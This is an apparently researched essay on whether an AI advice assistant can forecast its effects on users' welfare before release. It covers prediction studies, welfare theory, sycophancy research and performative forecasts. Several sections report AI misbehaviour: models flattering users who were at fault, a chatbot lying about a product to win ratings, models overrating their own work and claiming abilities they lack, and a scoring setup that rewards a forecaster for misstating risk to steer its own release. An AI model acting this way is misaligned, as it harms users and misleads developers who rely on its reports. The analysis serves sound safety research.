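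In the newest results, models forecast the size of effects much more accurately. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave models the plans that economists file before running a trial, and compared the models' forecasts with results that came out after their training data ended. For OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the comparison covered 862 forecasts about 21 papers. Half of these forecasts were off by less than 0.053 standard deviations, where a standard deviation measures how much people differ on the outcome.

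Most of the effects were small, so that error should be compared with the error of a simple guess. Guessing the average effect found in the other papers gave a median error of 0.082, and Astra's average squared error was 39% lower than that guess's. The models' stated uncertainty was also about right. For five of the six models, the ranges meant to contain the result 80% of the time contained it between 75% and 83% of the time.

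The assistant's developers could use this ability by writing a detailed plan for a trial of the assistant and asking a model to forecast the result. Vivalt found that longer plans tended to go with more accurate forecasts, but also notes that trials with detailed plans and clearly matched results may be the easiest to predict. A plan also has to describe the treatment. A few pages may be enough for a cash grant, but the assistant's treatment is everything it will say to ten million people, and the developers would need to know its behaviour to describe it. The effect may also be too small to forecast. Astra's average error was about 0.1 standard deviations, and the British trial of GPT-4o as an adviser found no lasting effect on well-being.

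Models predict people's reactions less accurately when an effect depends on the person or the situation. Cui and colleagues reran 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 in place of the participants, according to the paper *The AI interviewer*. GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions. In an interaction, one factor changes the effect of another, as when blunt advice helps confident people and discourages anxious ones. Much of the harm from an advice assistant could take this form. Accuracy also varies by subject. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) predicted the outcomes of 276 economics experiments with 78% accuracy, but the predictions were less reliable for experiments on ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas.

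A language model can simulate people's answers realistically and still misjudge how an intervention would change them. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, had three language models simulate 59,508 people from 62 countries who had taken part in an experiment on 11 ways of encouraging concern about the climate. The simulated answers looked realistic, with an average error for individuals only 7% larger than that of two simple statistical models fitted to real responses. But the language models' estimates of the interventions' effects were off by about 9 percentage points, twice as much as the statistical models' estimates. Showing the language models examples of similar people's answers made the simulations more realistic and the estimated effects worse in eight of nine comparisons.

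The errors were largest for action. Belief in climate change correlated only 0.11 with doing something about it among real participants, but 0.39 among simulated ones, and 0.75 with one style of prompt. A model with this flaw will tend to overestimate how many of the users who agree with its advice will follow it. Li and Ji used small, older models such as GPT-4o-mini, so current models may have less of this problem. The result still gives developers a reason to check predictions of behaviour separately, rather than trust a model because its simulated users sound like people.

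### Individual people

Predicting what a particular person will do is a different task. The most ambitious attempt is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) describe in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B using a dataset of more than 10 million choices made by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments, including games with repeated choices between slot machines with unknown payouts. They trained it on data from 90% of the participants and tested it on data from the rest.

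Centaur's average score corresponds to giving people's actual choices a probability of about 64%, compared with 56% for Llama before the fine-tuning and about 57% for models that psychologists had designed for the specific tasks. Centaur also did well when the researchers changed the task, for example by replacing the spaceships in a familiar game with magic carpets, or by adding a third option. Fine-tuning helped less with logical reasoning, which the researchers had deliberately left out of the training data, raising the score from about 15% to 19%.

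Most of these tests gave Centaur a person's earlier choices in the same experiment before it predicted the next one. An assistant forecasting before its release has no such record of its future users. Training a model as an assistant may also make it worse at predicting what people do. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports that researchers using Psych-201, a successor to Centaur's dataset, found that post-training (the stage that turns a raw language model into a chatbot) reduced the match with human behaviour across model families. A company that wants to predict how users will behave might therefore do better to use a specialized model than the assistant itself.

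Another approach is to give the model a lot of information about the person beforehand. A "digital twin" is a language model prompted with one real person's interviews or survey answers. Early results looked strong. According to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), twins that Park and colleagues built from interviews and surveys reproduced people's answers to a standard social survey 86% as well as the people themselves did when asked again. For twins built from Twin-2K-500, a dataset with more than 500 answers from each of about 2,000 people, the figure was about 88%.

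Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, then invited the people from Twin-2K-500 back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. The twins were 74.8% accurate, but the same model was 74.6% accurate when given only demographic facts, such as age and religion, and 73.4% accurate with no information about the person. Random answers scored 62.9%. Across people answering the same question, the correlation between the twins' answers and their humans' answers averaged 0.20. Even for average answers, they estimate that the twins provided about as much information as a survey of ten people.

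Most of a model's apparent accuracy comes from knowing how people typically answer each question. If nearly everyone rates clean air at 6 or 7 out of 7, a model can predict 6.5 for everybody and be very accurate without knowing anything about the individuals. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, separated knowledge of the question from knowledge of the person by subtracting the average human answer to each question. Across four datasets, the models explained only 2% to 11% of the remaining variation. In all four, predicting the average answer for everybody would have been more accurate than using the model.

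To test whether the rest was inconsistency in people's answers, Ahn and colleagues used people who had answered the same questions twice. About 61% of the variation persisted. Most of this stable part was people's views on particular questions, such as liking jazz but disliking cilantro, which a general description of a person doesn't reveal. The model recovered about a tenth of it, while people's own earlier answers recovered 58%. Fine-tuning on human answers made the models worse at this. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), a test of personality questionnaires, likewise found that low average error often comes from predicting how people usually score, though GPT-4 was a partial exception.

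The developers may not need to know which users will come to harm to predict how many will. But they do need to know how widely reactions vary, and simulated people tend to be too alike. In Peng and colleagues' data, Ahn and colleagues found that the spread of the model's answers to a typical question was 63% of the spread of real people's answers. A forecast with an error that large can miss nearly all the serious harm. Suppose users' reactions to some advice follow a bell curve, and people come to serious harm if their reaction is at least three standard deviations worse than average. Among ten million users, that is about 13,500 people. A model with the right average but 63% of the right spread would predict about ten.

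Fine-tuning helps models predict the spread of reactions, even though it doesn't help them predict individual ones. In one of Ahn and colleagues' comparisons, it raised the predicted spread from 63% to 93% of the human one, which would bring the forecast in this example up to about 6,300. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trained models on 2.9 million answers from about 400,000 people, and the best model matched the distributions of answers in entirely new studies 26% better than before training. But these are survey answers, and nobody knows whether extreme reactions to personal advice are as rare as a bell curve implies. If they are more common, both forecasts would be further off.

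### Reactions to the model's own answers

In almost all of this research, the model predicts how people react to something researchers wrote. Very few studies have tested whether a model can predict how people will react to an answer it is about to give.

The assistant in *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (Zeng, Das and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to foreseeing how people will react to its answers. The researchers trained a small assistant to write a draft, predict the user's reply, and revise the draft until it predicts a satisfied reply or reaches a revision limit. The user sees only the final version, but during training the researchers collected the user's reply to every draft, including the discarded ones, so that the assistant could learn from its wrong predictions. Its predictions became more accurate, and more accurate predictions were associated with larger improvements in its work.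 On maths problems it reached 79.6% accuracy, compared with 74.1% for an assistant trained only with ordinary reinforcement learning. In writing tasks, training it to predict replies reduced the number of replies it needed from the user by 17%.

But the "users" were another language model. The study shows that one model can learn to anticipate another. Both models came from the Qwen family, which may have made this easier. We can't tell from the study how well the assistant would predict people.

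The method is also an example of what Yudkowsky worried about, because the assistant changes its answer according to the reaction it expects. This is fairly harmless here because the training reward depended mostly on how well the assistant did the task, such as getting the maths right or writing code that passed its tests. Pleasing the user with wrong answers would have earned little reward. But a question like whether someone should leave their husband has no answer key, and an advice assistant that revises until it expects the user to be satisfied could settle on flattery as easily as on good advice. Zeng and colleagues also warn that an assistant lacking information only the user has must guess at the reply, and that revising on a guess would make it overconfident. Their assistant can ask the user a question instead, which isn't possible before release, when there is no user to ask.

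Forecasting an assistant's effect on its users would be harder than any of these tests, partly because conversations are long and each message depends on the ones before it, whereas a survey question is fixed. If a model had a 90% chance of predicting the gist of each reply, and its errors were independent, it would have a 12% chance of predicting twenty replies in a row. Many different conversations can lead to the same decision, so a forecast of the decision might still be right despite some of these errors, but the model would have to identify which errors matter.

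People's reactions also change as they use a system. Someone who reads a warning carefully the first time may skip it the tenth time, and people learn how to phrase a request to get the answer they want. Some stop trusting the assistant after one bad mistake, while others stop checking its advice after a run of good answers. Most of the experiments behind the encouraging results measure a response to one message or one programme, so they provide little evidence about how somebody will treat the assistant's advice after talking to it every night for six months.

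Millions of copies of the assistant will be giving advice at the same time. Suppose it tells people with back pain that a certain clinic in their city has short waiting times. That is true and helpful for the first fifty people who call, but if 5,000 people hear it in the same week, the clinic will have a long wait. Each copy might correctly predict that its own user will call the clinic and still be wrong about the wait, because the wait depends on what the other copies tell their users. A trial with 2,000 people spread across a country wouldn't reveal the problem, since only a handful would live near the same clinic.

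## Can a system tell whether people will end up better off?

Even if the assistant correctly predicts what it will tell its users and what they will do about it, it can't say whether they will be better off without a standard for how well a person's life is going. Philosophers disagree about that standard, and their main theories can lead to opposite conclusions from the same facts.

### Three theories of welfare

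The British philosopher Derek Parfit set out the usual division of theories of well-being in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). According to hedonism, a life goes well if it contains a lot of pleasure and little suffering. According to preference theories, it goes well if the person gets what they want. According to objective-list theories, some things, such as friendship, knowledge and health, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them.

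Suppose a man who used to see his friends three evenings a week now sees them once a week and spends the other two talking to a companion chatbot, a program that acts as a friend or partner. He enjoys those evenings more than he enjoyed going out, and says he wouldn't go back. A year ago, a forecaster predicted all of this, and also predicted that he would be better off. Whether that last prediction came true depends on which theory of welfare is correct.

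| Theory | Is he better off? | What could reverse the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Yes, because he enjoys his evenings more | His friends stop calling, and he is miserable when the company closes the service |
| Preference theory | Yes, because he has what he wants | He wants a family even more, and the chatbot keeps him from meeting anyone |
| Objective list | Probably not, because he has lost much of his friendship | Enjoyment is also on the list, and he has gained a great deal of it |

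The assistant can't settle the matter by picking the best theory, because each one has a well-known problem. The philosopher Robert Nozick challenged hedonism by imagining a machine that gives you any experiences you like while you float in a tank. Many people say they wouldn't plug in for life, so they seem to care about more than how their lives feel. Preference theories have trouble with preferences that the product itself creates. If the chatbot persuaded the man that his friends never understood him, his wish to avoid them is poor evidence that the chatbot is good for him. Some philosophers therefore count only the preferences he would have if he were fully informed, but then the forecaster has to predict what he would want in a situation that will never occur. An objective list avoids both problems, but somebody has to write it, and the man can reasonably ask who decided that his happy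 evenings are bad for him.

Almost any plausible theory of welfare counts an early death, a psychotic breakdown or the loss of one's savings as bad in ordinary cases, so the assistant can forecast serious harm without choosing a theory. Whether people will be better off on average depends much more on that choice, because small gains in enjoyment may come with small losses of friendship, and the theories weigh these differently.

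The developers could ask for separate forecasts of how much people will enjoy the assistant, whether they will want to keep it, and how often they will see their friends. The developers would then have to decide how much each outcome matters. That judgement would still be contestable, but they would be making it knowingly.

### Judging results by the standard that produced them

If the developers simply ask whether people will be better off, they leave the choice of standard to the assistant. This creates a problem that better predictions of behaviour can't fix:

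1. A standard of what is good for people, which the assistant acquired in training, guides what it does.
2. That standard is mistaken in some respect.
3. The assistant uses the same standard to judge the results it predicts.
4. So where the standard is mistaken, the assistant will tend to cause harm and forecast it as a benefit.

Suppose training has taught the assistant that people are better off when they feel supported. A woman describes a quarrel with her sister that was mostly her own fault, and the assistant takes her side. It correctly predicts that she will feel vindicated and stop calling her sister, and it counts this as a success. A more accurate model of the woman wouldn't change that judgment, because the assistant's prediction was already correct.

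The argument applies only to mistakes in the standard. An assistant can also fall short of a standard it applies correctly, such as by misreading a table of drug doses, and the argument doesn't rule out that it could predict such errors and warn the developers. Its forecast might therefore be quite useful for finding accidents but nearly useless for finding harm that it was trained to see as help.

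The most doubtful premise is that the assistant judges results by the same standard it acts on. A fraudster usually knows what is good for his victims but doesn't act on it. Similarly, a language model has learned from text what doctors, priests and economists count as harm, and it can apply any of their standards on request without following them in its own behaviour.

There is some evidence that AI models can recognise a fault and still commit it. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) examines sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to flatter users or agree with them too much. The researchers used a language model to classify thousands of replies by whether they endorsed what the user had done, and validated its classifications before relying on them. Models can therefore detect endorsement reliably while giving far too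 much of it. But the classifier didn't have to judge whether the endorsement was good for anyone.

Developers can use this ability by naming the standard in the question. They could ask how many users will tell an interviewer in a year that they see less of their families and regret it, rather than whether users will be better off. The assistant can then answer without relying on its own idea of a good life. This is a good answer to the argument wherever it applies, but the developers have to know what to ask about. If neither they nor the assistant has noticed that a standard is mistaken, the question will probably contain the same mistake.

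Models tend to judge their own work generously when nobody specifies a detailed standard. The research group Epoch AI has been testing models on jobs its staff do regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In the latest round, none of six recent models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, and the models preferred their own output to better human work (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to invent a machine-learning technique as good as one from a recent paper. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's gains, and Owen and Bye write in their subtitle that AI cannot yet automate AI R&D but will claim that it can.

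More capable models may not be fairer judges. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports that Jinming Yang and colleagues tested 20 models and found that greater capability did not reduce the models' preference for their own work, and could increase it.

These results would make sense if the models judged their work by the same standard they used to produce it. But the models may simply favour text that looks familiar, and none of the tests involved judging human welfare. The results make the premise more plausible but don't establish it for the assistant.

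### What users like and what is good for them

Approval is the mistaken standard that developers have most reason to worry about, because they commonly train assistants on people's ratings. An assistant trained this way could easily come to assume that a satisfied user is better off.

OpenAI relied too heavily on users' approval when it updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, in April 2025. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update gave users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings a new role in training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that this and other changes probably weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The new model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

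OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally looked good before the launch, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no pre-release test that measured sycophancy. It gave more weight to the users' response than to the testers' concerns, finished the rollout on a Friday and began withdrawing the update the following Monday.

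An assistant that judged the update by those same ratings would presumably have forecast that it would be good for people. OpenAI didn't publish figures on how users fared, so the episode provides no measurement of harm. Experiments are needed to measure the gap between approval and welfare.

Cheng and colleagues measured how common flattery was and what effects it had. They gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Other users had voted that the poster was in the wrong in every case, but the models said the poster was not at fault in 51% of cases on average.

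They then ran two experiments. In the first, 804 people imagined being the person at fault in a dispute and read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In the second, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that the researchers had made sycophantic or not. The table shows how much higher or lower people scored, on a scale from 1 to 7, after the sycophantic version.

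| | Imagined dispute | Own dispute |
|---|---|---|
| How far they thought they were in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −0.49 |

In both experiments, people rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. Cheng and colleagues suggest that people were less willing to make amends partly because the sycophantic model was less likely to mention the other person or their point of view.

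The experiments recorded people's intentions just after one conversation and did not check who later apologised. The flattered users may not have been worse off, either. A hedonist might say that someone who feels vindicated is happier than someone who feels guilty, though that could change if the friendship ends. The people most clearly at risk are those on the other side of the quarrel, who never used the chatbot. The developers' question covers only the ten million users, so an assistant could pass that test while leaving its users' families worse off.

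Asking people for their ratings later is one way to separate approval from benefit. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that a rating given at the end of a chat depends on what the user expects to happen, which the chatbot can influence by lying. Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution, and there is a 20% chance that a certain model has it. Buying the right television is worth 1, buying the wrong one −1, and buying nothing 0. If the chatbot says the television definitely has 8K, the shopper buys it and expects a value of 1, but the true expected value is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1), or −0.6. If the chatbot tells the truth, the shopper buys nothing and gets 0. The lie therefore scores higher than the truth when ratings reflect the shopper's expectations, but lower on average when they reflect what happens.

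Liang and colleagues trained one version of a shopping chatbot on immediate ratings and another on ratings given after a simulated outcome. They tested both versions on 200 people, who rated the chatbot after deciding whether to buy and again after buyers learned whether the product met their needs. "True utility" in the table is the score from the television example, except that a suitable product earns less than 1 if a cheaper suitable one was available.

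| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating after the decision (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating in hindsight (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Based on the first row alone, the two chatbots seem equally good. For the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, the study found no significant correlation between how satisfied people were after deciding and how well their decisions turned out.

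The training method also bears on the shared-error argument. A language model simulated both the outcomes and the ratings, and Liang and colleagues argue that the outcomes could even come from the chatbot's own model of the world, provided that they don't depend on what it told the user. A system's knowledge of consequences can then correct its own bad behaviour. But the example is easy, because everyone agrees on whether a television has 8K resolution. Hindsight would help less with the man and his companion chatbot. After a year of seeing less of his friends, he might rate his evenings with the chatbot highly, partly because it has changed what he wants.

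A trial of ordinary chatbot use produced a similar conflict between measures. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), from MIT and OpenAI, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, each combining a mode (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) with a type of topic (personal, impersonal or the person's own choice).

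Across the groups, people ended up slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less with other people. A forecaster would need a theory of welfare to say whether that was an improvement. Comparing topics raises the same problem. At a given level of use, people assigned to personal conversations were lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but less emotionally dependent on the chatbot.

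These effects were all small. For example, talking to the chatbot by voice instead of typing lowered loneliness by 0.03 or 0.04 on a scale from 1 to 4, and the difference in socialising between the engaging voice and text was not statistically significant. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so the overall changes could be due to holidays or the season, as Fang and colleagues point out. Like the British trial of GPT-4o as an adviser, this trial does not answer the developers' question.

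The results for heavy users are more worrying. People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, and they socialised less. People who trusted it more also became more dependent, which suggests that trust may be a poor measure of benefit. But the researchers didn't randomly assign anyone to use the chatbot heavily or to trust it. Someone whose marriage is failing, for example, may become lonelier and talk to a chatbot more as a result. We also can't learn much about heavy users from the trial's averages, because most participants used the chatbot for only a few minutes a day.

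### Good forecasters and rare events

The best AI systems are now very good at forecasting world events, so one might expect them to forecast their own effects well too. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on the forecasting platform Metaculus. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, down from 20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. If the two teams were equally good, a gap of at least 0.26 points would appear about 94% of the time.

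Other contests have had similar results. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI had probably caught up with people who have exceptional forecasting records (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). In September, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*).

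These results are for the strongest systems, many of which combine several models with specialised data and software. A team of all 274 bots in Wilson's comparison trailed the professionals by 12.08 points, and four of the ten professionals outranked every individual bot. An assistant fine-tuned to give advice on back pain and divorce won't necessarily forecast as well as the strongest systems.

Even the winners' skill would only partly carry over, because tournament questions are about events that people can check within months, so forecasters get many results to learn from. Hindustan Times describes how AI companies speed up this learning by giving a bot only the information available at some past date, asking it about events that have since happened, and repeating the process with different instructions. Nobody can do this with disasters that have never happened.

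Tournament questions also have clear answers. Metaculus can ask whether a law will pass and later check the result. Nobody can check in the same way whether ten million people are better off than they would have been without the assistant, because nobody can observe the same people over the same year both with and without it. A randomised trial with a control group that doesn't use the assistant can estimate the average difference, but only on the measure of welfare the researchers choose.

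Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), written by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, argues that AI's main advantage is speed. In half an hour, a model can do research that would take the author a week, and can ground nearly every part of a forecast in base rates, the frequencies of similar past events. For a new assistant, the closest base rates come from earlier versions and rival products. These may help predict common complaints, but they are little help in predicting a kind of failure that no earlier system was capable of.

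A good tournament score is also very weak evidence of skill with rare events. If a tournament has 300 independent questions, each about a disaster with a one in 1,000 chance of happening, there is a 74% chance that none of the disasters happens. In that case, a forecaster who said one in 10,000 every time will score better than one who gave the correct probability.

The developers might hope to avoid forecasting altogether by testing the assistant until they are confident that serious harm is rare. Statisticians have a simple formula for how much testing this takes. If each conversation has a probability p of causing serious harm, and the conversations are independent, the chance of getting through n of them without harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a rate of p with 95% confidence, the developers need this chance to be no more than 5%:

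(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p when p is small.

This is the rule of three. To show that the rate is below one in 1,000, the developers need about 3,000 conversations without harm. To show that it is below one in a million, they need about three million. If one conversation does cause harm, they need about 4.7 million in total to support the same claim. (Confidence of 95% here means that if the true rate were one in a million or higher, a clean run this long would happen at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the assistant is safe.)

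Three million conversations is a manageable number for a large company, but they have to be independent and resemble real use. Suppose the developers recruit 30,000 people who have 100 conversations each. If the danger depends on who the user is, such as whether they are prone to delusions, the sample size is effectively 30,000. Finding no harm would then show only that fewer than one person in 10,000 is harmed, which still allows up to 1,000 cases among ten million users. The developers would also have to notice each harm, and a test lasting a few weeks may miss a person who slowly gives up their friends.

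The rule is much more discouraging for catastrophes that affect everyone at once. Millions of conversations no longer count as millions of trials, because the danger might come from something all the copies of the assistant do together, or from a situation that arises once in a decade. If each year of worldwide use is one trial, it would take about 300 years without a catastrophe to show that the annual chance of one is below 1%, and the system and the world would both have to stay much the same throughout.

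Forecasters can also estimate how likely a rare event is from the more common failures that could cause it. Nuclear engineers do this for meltdowns by estimating how often pumps and valves fail and working out how those failures could combine. The assistant could similarly estimate how often it will recommend a dangerous dose, how often people will take it and how often they will reach a hospital in time. Developers could check each estimate against fairly common events. The method works well when people know how a disaster could happen and how the failures depend on each other. They know some of the ways an assistant's advice could lead to an overdose, but the estimate would leave out any that nobody has thought of.

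### The long run

The developers asked about a single year, but the assistant's effects will continue after it ends. James Lenman argued in "Consequentialism and Cluelessness" (2000) that nobody can foresee most of what follows from an action. In his example, a bandit raiding what is now southern Germany around 100 BC spares a pregnant woman. This seems an obviously good deed, but the woman is a distant ancestor of Hitler.

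Even a delay of a few minutes can change which sperm fertilises an egg, and so which child is born. That child will in turn affect when other people meet and have children. An assistant that keeps ten million people up late will have this effect many times over. Lenman concluded that the consequences we can foresee are a tiny part of the total, which is a serious problem for any theory that judges actions by all their consequences.

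The natural reply is that unforeseeable effects cancel out. The assistant could lead to the birth of a future tyrant, but so could its absence, and we have no reason to think either is more likely. Lenman doubted that ignorance alone justifies treating the possibilities as equally likely. Hilary Greaves defended the reply for cases like this in "Cluelessness" (2016). For every story in which helping an old woman across the road leads to disaster, there is an equally plausible one in which failing to help does. They balance in expectation, so we can decide whether to help based on the foreseeable good.

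Greaves thought a narrower problem remained, which she called complex cluelessness. It arises when we have specific reasons to expect large long-term benefits, other specific reasons to expect large long-term harms, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other. Her example was charity that saves children's lives in poor countries, which may affect population size, economic growth and politics for generations. Unlike the effects of chance meetings and conceptions, these effects aren't symmetric, so we can't assume they cancel out.

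It is hard to forecast whether a widely used AI advice assistant would leave people better off. It might make people better informed, or leave them less able to judge for themselves. Some lonely people might gain the confidence to look for a partner, while others might stop looking, and either change could affect how many children are born. The assistant might relieve overworked doctors, or give governments an excuse to train fewer of them. All of these effects are plausible, and nobody knows how to work out their combined effect. Humans face the same difficulty when they forecast the effects of any new technology.

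A small error in estimating long-run effects can reverse a forecast, as a made-up example shows. Suppose the assistant's first-year benefit is worth 1 unit, and its long-run effect will be either +100 or −100. If p is the probability that the long-run effect is good, the expected total is 1 + 100p − 100(1 − p), or 200p − 99. This is positive only if p is above 49.5%, so the release looks worthwhile at 50% and harmful at 49%.

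Greaves considered whether a reasonable person in such cases should hold a range of probabilities instead of a single one, but she left open how to decide from a range. If the assistant can only place p between 45% and 55%, the expected total could be anywhere from −9 to +11. Even a perfect forecast of the first year would barely narrow that range. The developers can reasonably limit their question to one year, as long as they don't assume the answer also holds for later years.

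## What happens when the forecast changes the outcome?

A forecast is performative if announcing it changes the probability of the event it is about. A forecast of the assistant's effects can be performative, unlike a forecast of rain. The developers want the forecast so they can decide whether to release the assistant. If it predicts serious harm, they may cancel the release, and then the harm won't happen. A published forecast could also change how people use the assistant. Users who read that it sometimes gets drug doses wrong may start checking doses with a pharmacist.

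### Predictions that people react to

In 1948, the sociologist Robert Merton described the best-known case, in which a sound bank fails because a rumour that it is about to fail makes depositors rush to withdraw their money. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009) describes the story as a fictitious parable. Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. Predictions can also defeat themselves, as when drivers hear that a road will be jammed and all take another one.

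Forecasts that change the outcome looked like a serious problem for social science, because a correct theory might give predictions that became false as soon as anyone published them. Two papers from 1954 argued that correct public predictions are still possible. Herbert Simon considered election polls, which may lead some people to change their vote. Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, considered prices. If forecasters announce a high price for wheat, farmers may plant more and push the price down, while a low forecast may have the opposite effect. A forecast somewhere in between should still be right after the farmers have reacted.

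The same reasoning works for probabilities. Let p be the announced probability of an event, and let f(p) be its actual probability once people have heard p. The forecast is accurate if f(p) = p, and such a forecast is called a fixed point.

A fixed point must exist if f is continuous, that is, if a tiny change in the forecast never makes the actual probability jump. Because f(p) is a probability, it can't be below 0 when p = 0 or above 1 when p = 1. The curve of f therefore starts on or above the line where f(p) = p and ends on or below it, and a continuous curve can't do that without touching the line. Simon used a more general result, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, as did Grunberg and Modigliani. It also covers forecasts of several quantities at once.

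The theorem doesn't help anyone find the fixed point. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecasters have to know exactly how people will react, including how much they will believe the forecast. The theorem's conditions may also fail. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in otherwise well-behaved economies, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it is based on a very narrow class of data.

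There can also be more than one fixed point. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI publishes the probability of a run on a bank, and readers use it to decide whether to withdraw their money. The actual probability is

f(p) = p − 1.5 (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The last term is zero when p is 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, so a published forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% would be accurate. The bank's finances are the same in each case, but its customers face a small or large risk depending on which forecast the newspaper prints.

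### When the forecast decides the release

Suppose the advice assistant has a 30% chance of causing serious harm during the year if the developers release it, and no chance if they don't. They will release it only if it forecasts a risk below 10%. If it forecasts less than 10%, they release it and the risk is 30%. If it forecasts 10% or more, they hold it back and the risk is zero, so no forecast is accurate.

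Even if the assistant knew everything about itself and its users, no forecast it gave would be accurate. The theorem doesn't apply here because f drops abruptly from 30% to zero when the forecast reaches 10%. The case resembles a program built to do the opposite of what is predicted, except that here the developers' response makes the forecast wrong, and they have a good reason to respond.

The developers could remove the jump by deciding partly at random. Suppose they release the assistant with probability 1 − p, so that a worse forecast makes a release less likely. The risk is then 0.3 × (1 − p), and the forecast is accurate when

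p = 0.3 (1 − p), which gives p = 0.3 / 1.3 ≈ 23%.

At a forecast of 23%, the developers release the assistant 77% of the time, and 77% of 30% is 23%. The forecast is accurate, but it reflects both the assistant's danger and the developers' caution. Even for an assistant that was certain to cause serious harm if released, the accurate forecast would be only 50%, because the developers would hold it back half the time.

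The mixing is worse when the decision depends more sharply on the forecast. Suppose the developers always release the system if the forecast is below 9% and never release it if the forecast is above 11%, and the chance of release falls steadily in between. The table compares the accurate forecasts under the two rules.

| Risk if the developers release | Accurate forecast, gradual rule | Accurate forecast, sharp rule |
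|---|---|---|
| 30% | 23.1% | 10.3% |
| 60% | 37.5% | 10.6% |
| 100% | 50.0% | 10.8% |

Under the sharp release rule, the forecast depends almost entirely on whether the developers will release the assistant. They could still calculate how dangerous it is by dividing the forecast by the chance of release, but an error of 0.3 percentage points in the forecast would make the assistant look half or twice as dangerous as it is. Someone outside the company who doesn't know the release rule can't do this calculation.

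### Asking only about a release

The developers can avoid this by asking the system how likely serious harm is if they release it. The right answer is 30% whatever they then decide, as long as users don't change their behaviour because of the forecast. So an accurate forecast exists, and it measures only the danger.

Rewarding the assistant for an accurate forecast is difficult because the developers learn whether the forecast was good only if they release the assistant, and the forecast affects whether they do. Suppose they release it with probability 1 − p, where p is now the stated risk on release, and apply Brier's rule (the squared distance between the forecast and what happened) after each release. They must also choose a penalty for when they don't release it. The table shows the expected penalty for three forecasts when the true risk is 30%.

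| Stated risk | Chance of release | Expected penalty if non-release costs 0 | Expected penalty if non-release costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 30% | 70% | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| 100% | 0% | 0.00 | 1.00 |

If non-release carries no penalty, the best-scoring answer is 100%, because the developers will then never release the assistant or test the claim. If non-release carries a penalty of 1, the best-scoring answer is 0%, because it guarantees a release. The second scheme is plausible, because it is equivalent to awarding one point minus the Brier penalty after a release and no points otherwise.

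A penalty between these extremes can work, but only by luck. If the penalty for non-release is 0.21, the honest forecast of 30% ties with 100% for the best expected score. But 0.21 is 0.3 × 0.7, so the developers would need to know the risk already to choose that penalty. If they chose 0.25 instead, the best forecast would be about 27%.

Economists and computer scientists have studied the same problem in company decisions. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company that will invest in either solar or wind energy, whichever seems more likely to be profitable. The current forecast gives solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind a 2/5 chance. An expert agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3. The company pays experts for improving the forecast, but only for the option it chooses, because it never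 learns how the other would have turned out.

The expert can expect to make money by misleading the company into the worse investment. If the expert is honest, the company chooses wind and pays nothing, because the expert had nothing to add to the forecast for wind. If the expert falsely claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, and the expert can expect a payment of 2/9 for correcting the forecast for solar.

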